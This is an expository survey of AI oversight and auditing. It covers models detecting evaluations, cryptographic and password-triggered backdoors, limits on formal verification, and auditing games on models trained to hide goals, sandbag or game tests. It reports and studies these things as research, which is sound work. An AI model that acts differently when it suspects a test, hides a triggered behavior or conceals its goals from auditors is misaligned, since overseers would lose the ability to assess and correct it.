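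Replayed traffic contains few of the rare situations that could do the most damage, and Williams and colleagues still consider traditional stress tests crucial for those. An overseer can include dangerous requests far more often than users make them and still draw valid inferences, as long as each one looks like a real request of the same kind. A policy with no memory and no other cue must treat identical requests the same way. The overseer can then measure the failure rate for each kind of request and weight it by how common that kind is in use. However, it is hard to find enough convincing examples of rare requests.

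Agents are harder to fool because they can inspect their surroundings. A realistic test may need a working company network, plausible colleagues and websites that respond properly, and one missing file can reveal the test. Agents can also use time as a clue, since a tester can set a false date but can't supply news of events that haven't happened yet. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a firmware update, with a delay of several months built in to make detection less likely.

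Testers may be unable to fake some of the clues that a model is in deployment. In Srivastava's cryptographic construction, every input in deployment comes with a code that only the deployment environment can compute, and the model misbehaves when the code is valid. A tester without the secret has practically no chance of producing a valid code, so the model looks safe in tests even though it misbehaves on every real input. The proof assumes that the tester can't run the model's checking function separately, since that would make it easy to construct valid pairs of inputs and codes. Digital signatures raise a similar problem for testing agents with internet access, because a tester can copy an old message signed by a bank but can't forge a new one.

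A developer could also try to make the model ignore the clues. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, trained two open models to make it hard for a small classifier reading their final layer to distinguish the two settings. One behavior the training aimed to suppress was writing insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. The training could remove the unwanted behavior, but in some runs the classifier could still identify the setting, and in others the behavior returned as the training pressure increased. The method also needs examples labeled by setting, so it offers little protection against clues the developer hasn't noticed.

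Better AI will help testers build realistic scenarios, but it will also help systems recognize them as tests. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question whether testers or systems will gain more. Similarly, in computer security, virus writers try to make their programs detect the decoy computers that antivirus companies set up, and the companies respond with better decoys. Current tests are often unconvincing. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

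An overseer can also restrict real use until it matches the tests. A system that only sorts insurance claims, sees only a standard form and keeps no memory between claims has few ways to tell a test from a real case. A general assistant with web access and long-term memory has many ways to do so, and removing them would make it much less useful.

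## What access to a model's internals adds

An overseer with white-box access has a complete description of the policy, because the weights and the software that runs them determine the probability of every action on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Santos-Grueiro's theorem therefore no longer applies. A policy that is always safe and one that misbehaves only outside tests must have different weights, even if their test transcripts are identical. The remaining obstacle is the computation needed to reach a conclusion about all inputs from billions of weights.

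Having a model's weights can help an overseer who doesn't understand how the network works. The overseer can run the model as often as computing power allows, reset it before each test and see the exact probability of every token. In Shihab and colleagues' example, where a model's behavior shifts slightly in one of 64 situations, an auditor with the weights needs 64 runs instead of roughly 160,000 sampled actions. The provider also can't change the model's answers after handing over the weights, although the overseer must still check that the provider deploys the same weights.

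An overseer with access to the weights still needs data from use to estimate how often a policy will fail there, because the weights contain no information about what people will ask the system or which files an agent will find.

### Claims about every input

Many neural networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with 0. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network for violations of a simple linear property, such as "the output never exceeds 0.5", is NP-complete. As Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment*, this holds even if the inputs are bounded.

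A problem is in NP if a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. Here, a solution is an input that violates the property, and a computer can check it by running the network on that input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

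Checking a network is this hard because ReLU networks can evaluate logical formulas. If x and y are bits, 1 − x computes "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". These two operations are enough to build a network that outputs 1 exactly when a given formula is true. Checking whether that network ever outputs 1 is the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution, which was the first problem proved NP-complete.

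An exact check is still possible. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once all the settings are fixed, the network is a linear function that a computer can check quickly. But 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of settings. Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou rule out many combinations at once, and Agarwal considers them practical for moderate-sized components, such as the controller in a device. Checking only realistic inputs may not make the problem easier. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that some questions about explaining a network's output stay in the same complexity class under that restriction.

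NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Some networks are easy to check, and a developer could try to train one that is. Stating the property to check is a harder problem for a chatbot's overseer, because "never gives instructions for making chlorine gas" is not a linear inequality. The overseer could attach a second network that classifies replies as harmful or harmless and verify the two together, but the proof would cover only what the classifier recognizes as harmful.

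### Rice's theorem

For unrestricted programs, the problem is undecidable, not just slow to solve. By Rice's theorem (1953), if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contrasts these properties with properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which are easy to check.

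No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever responds unsafely. For any program Q, one can write a new program that, whatever its input, first runs Q and then responds unsafely. The new program is unsafe exactly if Q eventually finishes, so an algorithm that could identify every unsafe program would also reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

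The theorem doesn't apply directly to a model with a fixed context length and finite numerical precision, as Agarwal acknowledges. Such a model has finitely many possible prompts and finishes its computation on each token. Running all 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens would settle the question in principle, but is impossible in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, such as one that ignores its input and always answers "no".

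Gumbau Mezquita argues that finite hardware does not remove the obstacle, using Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. But the theorem covers finite structures of any size. If a regulator limits a system's memory, the system has only finitely many configurations, and an algorithm can check them all, though far too slowly to be practical.

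Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own code, and proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a system now certified as safe will still be safe after its next change. But an overseer doesn't need an algorithm that works for every change. The overseer could reject any change that doesn't come with a proof of safety, though this would also exclude some harmless improvements.

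### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines the computational obstacle with a statistical one. A verifier, in this framework, takes a system and declares it aligned or unaligned. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all of these properties:

- Soundness: it never approves a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters.

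Any two are possible together.

| Properties kept | Example | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | An exact solver | Tractability |
| Soundness and tractability | A quick method that approves a system only if it finds a proof | Completeness |
| Completeness and tractability | Approving every system | Soundness |

The computational half of the argument consists of Katz and colleagues' result and, for unrestricted programs, Rice's theorem. It applies to an overseer who has the model's weights.

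The statistical half starts from the fact that a tractable verifier can run the system on only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system respond identically. The verifier must therefore give both systems the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. This follows only if the verdict depends only on the responses. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a tractable verifier has plenty of time to read every parameter.

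In Agarwal's running example, each system has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if its input x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal notes that no verifier can distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06 without testing an input between those values. An overseer with white-box access can read θ directly, but even a black-box auditor needs only one test, at x = 0.05, where the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Rejecting every system that outputs 0 there is sound, and the only aligned system it rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05.

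Agarwal also calculates that a verifier with n questions must wrongly reject aligned systems across an interval of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. The proof sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its questions, but an auditor who knows the standard in advance can ask about the boundary itself.

The statistical half therefore limits only black-box verifiers, and only for properties they cannot settle with any small set of questions. Agarwal claims that this limit would remain even if P = NP. That is false for an overseer with the weights, at least for the linear properties that Katz and colleagues studied, because there would then be a sound, complete and tractable way to check them. If P ≠ NP, the trilemma still holds for white-box verifiers, but it follows from the computational half alone.

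Agarwal's experiment has a similar problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verifier, interval bound propagation, calculates each unit's output range from the ranges of its inputs. It certified a box covering 49 percent of the region but not one covering 64 percent, and for the whole region it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal attributes this failure to the statistical theorem.

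The method is a likelier cause, because it ignores how units depend on one another. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the method puts ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. An exact check of this network would be easy, because each hidden unit switches on or off along a line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. Checking each piece separately would also show whether the network has the property, which its 95 percent accuracy on a grid of points does not establish.

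Agarwal's practical advice, which does not depend on the statistical half, is that a safety claim should state which of the three properties the method gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts that this figure accurately describes results on an internal set of test prompts, but it sets no limit on how the model responds to other prompts.

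### Srivastava's probe theorem

Srivastava presents a positive result for white-box evaluation. It concerns a probe, a classifier that inspects a model's internals as the model processes an input. This probe predicts whether the input is a trigger. Its sensitivity, α₁, is the share of triggers it flags, and its specificity, α₀, is the share of other inputs it leaves unflagged. The probe's quality is

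γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1

A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses at random has γ = 0. A probe that is right on 90 percent of triggers and 90 percent of other inputs has γ = 0.8.

The theorem gives a number of samples that is supposed to be enough to estimate the deployment risk to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of a larger error:

m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

The evaluator needs this many samples from deployment and the same number from the evaluation distribution, or about 1.5 million of each when γ = 0.8, ε_R = 0.01 and η = 0.05.

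Srivastava concludes that probing overcomes the limits on black-box testing, but only the white-box evaluator gets samples from deployment. Those samples are enough to explain its advantage. With them, a black-box evaluator could reach the same accuracy and confidence by averaging the losses on about 18,400 responses, while Srivastava's formula requires about 990,000 even with a perfect probe. Neither number is a minimum, so the comparison doesn't prove that probing needs more responses.

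The estimator in the proof is also wrong when the probe makes mistakes. Suppose that 10 percent of inputs are triggers, the model always fails on triggers and never on other inputs, and the probe correctly classifies 90 percent of each. The average loss on triggers is 1, but Srivastava's supposedly unbiased formula gives 0.56 even with unlimited data. The estimated overall risk is about 0.012, but the true risk is 0.1. The formula combines the average losses on flagged and unflagged inputs without accounting for how many inputs are in each group. A corrected formula would have to divide by the share of triggers among the inputs used to measure losses. If those inputs came from tests with few triggers, the evaluator would need far more samples than the theorem states.

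A probe can count suspected triggers in real traffic without anyone judging the responses, and it can raise an alarm before the model replies. However, the overseer must know how accurate the probe is, which normally requires labeled examples of the trigger. A probe can also detect a trigger only when the model is run on an input that contains it. If one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, a set of 1,000 tests will contain none 99 percent of the time, and even a perfect probe will have nothing to flag.

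Srivastava's cryptographic construction provides a better argument for white-box access. In it, a model misbehaves on inputs that come with a valid code. A black-box tester has practically no chance of producing such an input, but the model must contain the function that checks the code. An overseer who finds that function in the weights can choose any code, compute the matching input and trigger the misbehavior with a single query. If the model checks a digital signature instead, the overseer can find the check in the weights but can't learn from it how to produce a valid signature.

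### What auditors do with the weights

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits because auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Their argument doesn't rest on a theorem like Srivastava's. The strongest attacks use gradients, which measure how small changes to the model's input would change its output. An auditor can use them to adjust a prompt step by step to make a harmful response more likely. Fine-tuning a model on a few examples can bring out an ability that it doesn't show when prompted.

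An auditor with access to the internals can use attacks and fine-tuning to produce new behavior and demonstrate it to others. These methods make it easier to refute the claim that a system never does X, but a failed search doesn't verify that claim. Gradients, for instance, help only if a prompt that is close to working already changes the output slightly. If a network compares a whole password at once, a nearly correct password may not change the output.

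Dwork and colleagues proved a large gap between seeing a program's past predictions and being able to run it. This supports auditors' demands to query a system more directly than it supports their demands to read its code. Srivastava equates passive, adaptive and white-box evaluation with Dwork and colleagues' sample, query and code access. But Dwork and colleagues' auditors all examine the same population, whatever their access, so the comparison between them doesn't include the advantage that Srivastava gives to white-box evaluators.

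### Do internals leave the same ambiguity as behavior?

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that interpretability is no better than testing at showing what a model has learned. Arvan compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity, and then to lie. All evidence from before the model gains power fits both possibilities. According to Arvan, this includes evidence from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into algorithms that people can understand, because researchers can study the network in only a tiny share of possible situations. Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably establish that a model is aligned, and that society should control AI as it controls people, through policing, military force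 and social incentives.

Arvan's argument is right about transcripts, where it resembles the counting argument about unseen inputs, but it doesn't apply to the weights. If a model would start lying on a certain date, its weights differ from those of a model that would not, and something in its computation must depend on the date. Arvan calls the number of functions a model could learn practically infinite, but 1.75 trillion parameters, Arvan's figure for ChatGPT, can encode at most 2^(28 trillion) functions at 16 bits each, and a trained model computes only one of them. Working out what that function does on every input may take too much computation, but Arvan's argument doesn't address that difficulty.

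Arvan's argument is stronger against the way researchers usually interpret models. They usually record activations on a sample of inputs, propose an explanation that fits those activations and assume that it holds for other inputs, rather than deriving it from the weights alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) agrees that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence, and describes this as a feature of all inference from finite data.

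Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed the ambiguity in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behavior without the rest. They also tested candidate algorithms by changing values inside the network and checking whether the algorithm's output changed in the same way.

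- Several circuits reproduced the network's behavior perfectly.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Different algorithms passed the intervention test with perfect scores.
- One algorithm matched several different parts of the network.

This ambiguity would not matter to an overseer who only wants to predict the network's output. "Exclusive or" has four possible inputs, and every explanation that reproduces the network's behavior is right about all four. The danger arises when two explanations agree on the inputs researchers studied but disagree on others. An overseer with a copy of the model can then look for an input on which the explanations disagree and run the model on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts behavior or lets people control it, even if it isn't unique.

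Other researchers defend interpretability by arguing that knowing a model's mechanisms narrows the candidate policies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) emphasizes that a mechanistic explanation identifies which parts cause a behavior, and so indicates how to change it. Researchers can test such an explanation by changing those parts, which they can't do with transcripts alone. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts a camera will show a smiling face, either because it predicts that a person will smile or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. The output is the same in both cases, but only the first reason is harmless. The paper proposes distinguishing such cases with heuristic arguments, which are formal but open to revision, and might be easier to find than proofs or explanations that people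 can understand.

These replies assume that people or their tools can follow the relevant part of the computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that networks with general intelligence rely on few, if any, vital concepts that humans cannot understand. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that the interpretable structure already found in large language models refutes the most pessimistic view, but concedes that the degree of understanding needed for safety may not be achievable.

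### Showing that something is absent

The most demanding use of interpretability is to show that a model lacks some ability or hidden behavior. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed. They write that behavioral tests can confirm only that a capability is present. Their list also includes detecting intentions that a model's outputs hide and giving guarantees for inputs outside the tested distribution.

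The same survey explains why current methods struggle with this. An analysis may find one computation behind a behavior and miss others that contribute to it. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while a deceptive plan might unfold over thousands. Even correctly identifying a mechanism doesn't guarantee control, partly because other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one (the "hydra effect"). Barez and colleagues also note that many studies rely on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

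An incomplete explanation of a model has much the same limits as an incomplete set of tests. Finding a circuit that recognizes a trigger is strong evidence that the model has a trigger, just as a single bad reply refutes the claim that it never gives one. Failing to find such a circuit shows little unless the analysis accounts for everything in the network that could affect the output. Likewise, if a model hides an ability from its examiners, as in Mahran's theory, its weights must contain whatever produces that ability. But only a sufficiently complete analysis could show that a model has no hidden ability.

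A partial analysis can still reduce risk. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that a safety method may work even if its assumptions are unproven. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* advises against relying on interpretability, although it acknowledges that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. It also suggests strengthening black-box methods, for example by having a second model check the first one's written reasoning for suspicious intentions.

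### The password policy

Reading the weights can make the password policy easy to audit. Suppose the password is 101 and the network checks it with a single unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). The unit outputs 1 on the password and 0 on the other seven three-bit strings. Its weights are positive where the password has a 1 and negative where it has a 0, so an overseer can read the password from their signs. The same design works for 200 bits, where a black-box auditor might need more than 10⁶⁰ questions. An overseer may also be able to prove that there is no password. If every weight attached to the input is zero, the network gives every string the same response, and one test shows whether that response is safe.

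A different design makes the weights nearly useless for determining whether any input triggers an unsafe response. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient method can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a network feeds its 200-bit input into such a generator and responds unsafely if the 400-bit output equals a target stored in the weights. One developer picks a secret password and stores the generator's output for it. Another stores 400 coin tosses, so the chance that any password exists is at most 1 in 2²⁰⁰. The overseer can see the generator and the target in each network but has no efficient way to tell which network has a password, because any such method would also distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. If the inputs were only 20 bits long, the overseer could run the generator on all 1,048,576 of them.

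Even without finding the password, the overseer could reject every network that contains a comparison with a stored target, since such a comparison is suspicious in itself. This rule would also reject the second developer's network, which is almost certainly safe. In Agarwal's terms, the overseer would give up completeness and keep soundness, provided it could recognize every such comparison.

That is easy in these examples because each network has a simple, visible design. In a trained network, the comparison could be spread over many units that also do other work. Barez and colleagues describe how individual neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. A developer could also deliberately obfuscate the comparison. An agent's weights may not contain the password at all. If the agent follows instructions it finds in a file, whoever writes the file can choose the password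 after the audit.

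## Experiments on models with known hidden behavior

An overseer who audits a real model rarely finds out whether the audit missed something. To avoid this problem, researchers train a model to have a particular hidden goal or habit, then ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. They call the trained model a "model organism" and the exercise an "auditing game". Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the auditors and compare the tools the auditors used.

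### Four teams and one hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's replies during training. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams of researchers then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They used ordinary prompting, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that people can often label. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed.

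The result is only weak evidence that white-box access helps. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth team. That team also lacked the training data, in which auditors can find a goal without examining the model's activations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a second game from 2025, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents later in 2025.

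### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 models made from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behavior into models in two ways, using either conversations that display it or fictional documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

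The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It could write about 25,000 tokens and then had to name ten possible hidden behaviors. The audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of audited model and tool set. The agent could always chat with the audited model, and in most audits it had one extra tool.

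| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. In the second method, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the reply. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Honesty steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, which should make its replies more honest.

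The best black-box tools beat every white-box tool overall. The five white-box tools helped with the easiest group, the models trained on documents and on the weaker form of concealment, raising the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. Against the stronger form of concealment, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. For models trained on conversations and on the stronger concealment, no tool of either kind raised it by more than 2.1 points.

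Black-box methods may have done better partly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues made the models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 percent of audits in the easiest group. Each of those models had trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw, so it is unsurprising that it reveals the flaw when it continues a document. A flaw that arises in ordinary training probably wouldn't come with such documents.

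The most helpful tool also depends on the behavior. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and 15 with helper-assisted prefilling. Another behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the agent find it. But when the models wrote the user's turn, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

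### Evidence that the auditor did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fit only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for sycophancy.

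Some tools made the audit worse by producing false leads. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent used its budget investigating these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the model themselves about a third as often as agents without them.

The agent's main difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis. Given the list of 14 behaviors, it could have named ten at random and succeeded 71 percent of the time, more often than it did on average with any tool. In learning-theory terms, the list is a small policy class, and knowing it would have helped the agent more than either kind of access did, but nobody has such a list for a real model.

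### When models explain themselves

A white-box tool adds nothing if the auditor could have got the same information by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how the models explain their decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

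The auditor, a pair of language models, received ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in 90 other cases. In some runs it also received the model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases.

| Accuracy on unseen cases | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
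| With the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Vote of decision trees that fit | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the models was at least as good as any white-box tool when they explained themselves truthfully. When they didn't, the best method was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact in the input contributes to the decision. A simpler gradient-based method also helped, but tools that read off what the activations represent, including sparse autoencoders, did not. Zhong and colleagues found that those tools mostly detected which facts were present, whether or not the model used them.

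The method in the last row of the table needs neither access to internals nor a language model. A program generates decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions and takes a majority vote among them. On models with false explanations, it performed almost exactly as well as relevance patching. Its advantage over the language-model auditor is that it assumes the rule is a decision tree, so correctly restricting the policy class again helped about as much as the best white-box tool.

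With four facts in the rule, every method's accuracy was between 57 and 61 percent, hardly better than always giving the more common answer, which is right up to 60 percent of the time. The decisions alone were not enough because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 rules, and there are more than a million balanced rules that use four of ten facts, even if each fact has only two values. Relevance patching raised the auditor's score for identifying the relevant facts from 34 to 57, where 100 means naming exactly the right ones. But it raised accuracy only from 57 to 61 percent, because the auditor still didn't know how the facts combined.

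The gap between the tools narrowed as the auditor saw more decisions. Relevance patching added about ten points when the auditor saw three decisions, and less as the number grew. It estimates how the output depends on each fact, which is similar to what an auditor would learn by changing one fact and rerunning the model. White-box access here therefore seems partly to replace further questions.

### Behavior that nobody planted

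In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behavior that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked through models' responses for surprising behavior and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

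The researchers then gave a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings, so a weak auditor is unlikely to be the reason the tools didn't help.

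The same types of tool have worked on planted behavior. *Activation Oracles* (2025), an earlier paper led by Karvonen, tested them on models trained to keep secrets. When the task was to guess a secret word that a model would only hint at, the oracles were right 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best other interpretability tool. On a task with hidden instructions, they scored 59 percent against 52. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted and natural behavior differ because a planted secret shows up in the activations as an out-of-place concept, such as a word that appears nowhere in the conversation, while natural behavior usually has its cause in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part caused it. The descriptions from the tool that puts activations into words included both the cause and the behavior in most cases, but explicitly linked them in only 0.6 percent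 of the cases where the edit mattered.

This doesn't show that interpretability fails on natural behavior in general. All three tools read activations, as did most of the tools that failed in Pando. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that intervene on the model because those come close to running the edited prompt, and they studied only behavior that a prompt edit could explain. An overseer with access to the model would run the edit instead, and needs interpretability most for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Still, the tools' failure on the easier questions makes them less likely to succeed on these harder ones.

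Karvonen and colleagues had more success with learning from behavior. They trained models on the results of thousands of such edits, and the models became much better at predicting the effects of new ones, including on prompts from a different source. A model trained to predict its own behavior did no better than another model trained on the same data, so the improvement apparently came from the experimental results and not from special insight into itself.

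### How the training method changes the result

If planted behaviors are easier to detect with interpretability tools than natural ones, auditing games overstate what those tools can do. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this by planting the same behaviors with seven training methods, which were adjusted until the models showed each behavior about equally often. The behaviors were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

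How well four interpretability tools revealed a behavior still varied widely with the training method. The most realistic method, which mixed the new data into one of the model's original training stages, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Distillation, in which a fresh model of a different type learns the behavior from another model's conversations, made them even harder to interpret. These results don't provide a simple correction, because the ranking of the other training methods depended on the behavior, the tool and the type of model.

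More realistic models aren't always harder to interpret, however. The original Pando models had lost much of their ability to explain themselves and hold a conversation. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of them with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next words, improved most on the models that regained the most ability. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain its poor performance in Pando.

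Wang and colleagues also trained models to give biased answers to medical questions and audited 163 of them. One bias was to recommend low doses for Asian patients, and another was to favor aggressive treatment for the young. The auditor, again an AI agent, started with ten examples of biased answers. All three white-box tools helped it identify the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at identifying the age bias. Black-box audits did best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (the correlation was 0.79). As in Pando, prompting works well when the model states the real reason for its answer, but an auditor can't tell in advance whether an unfamiliar model will do so.

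### What the success rates leave out

Auditors in these games know there is something to find. The prompt for one audit in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tells the auditor that the model has a secret word and is trained to hide it. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behavior, and the agent must name ten candidates regardless of what it has seen. The scores therefore measure how often an audit finds a behavior that exists. An overseer also needs to know how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model, which these scores don't measure.

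Suppose that 1 in 100 models has a hidden goal, and that an audit detects 58 percent of these but raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the others. Only about 1 in 18 alarms would then be correct. A clean result would lower the chance of a hidden goal from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, which is not much reassurance if the goal is dangerous. The 10 percent is invented, because AuditBench doesn't provide a false alarm rate. Measuring that rate would be difficult, since ordinary models also have oddities and an auditor who reports one isn't necessarily wrong.

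The lists of behaviors are also short. The fourteen behaviors and the three medical biases are not random samples of the ways a model could go wrong, so an average over either list is weak evidence about the next unknown behavior. Most of the planted behaviors appear fairly often in suitable conversations, and none requires anything like a 20-bit password to trigger it. Like Santos-Grueiro's demonstration with Llama-3.2-3B, these experiments show that a developer can install a hidden behavior, but they don't measure how often training produces one by accident.

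The games show that black-box audits can find behavior that a model won't admit to, and that white-box access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find such behavior.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

Other experiments estimate how often a known type of failure will occur after release. By the rule of three, an overseer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can exclude only failure rates above about 0.3 percent. Jones and colleagues tried to estimate lower rates by measuring how close each test query came to producing a failure.

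1. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single reply shows the behavior. It can be tiny but still measurable, for example from the probabilities the model gives to the words of a harmful answer.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Assume that among the highest scores, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale: ln S = aψ + b.
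4. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The third step, the tail assumption, comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values approach one of three types of distribution as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail has this straight-line form.

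The assumption means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with this tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful replies can thus predict that a harmful reply is likely in a larger deployment.

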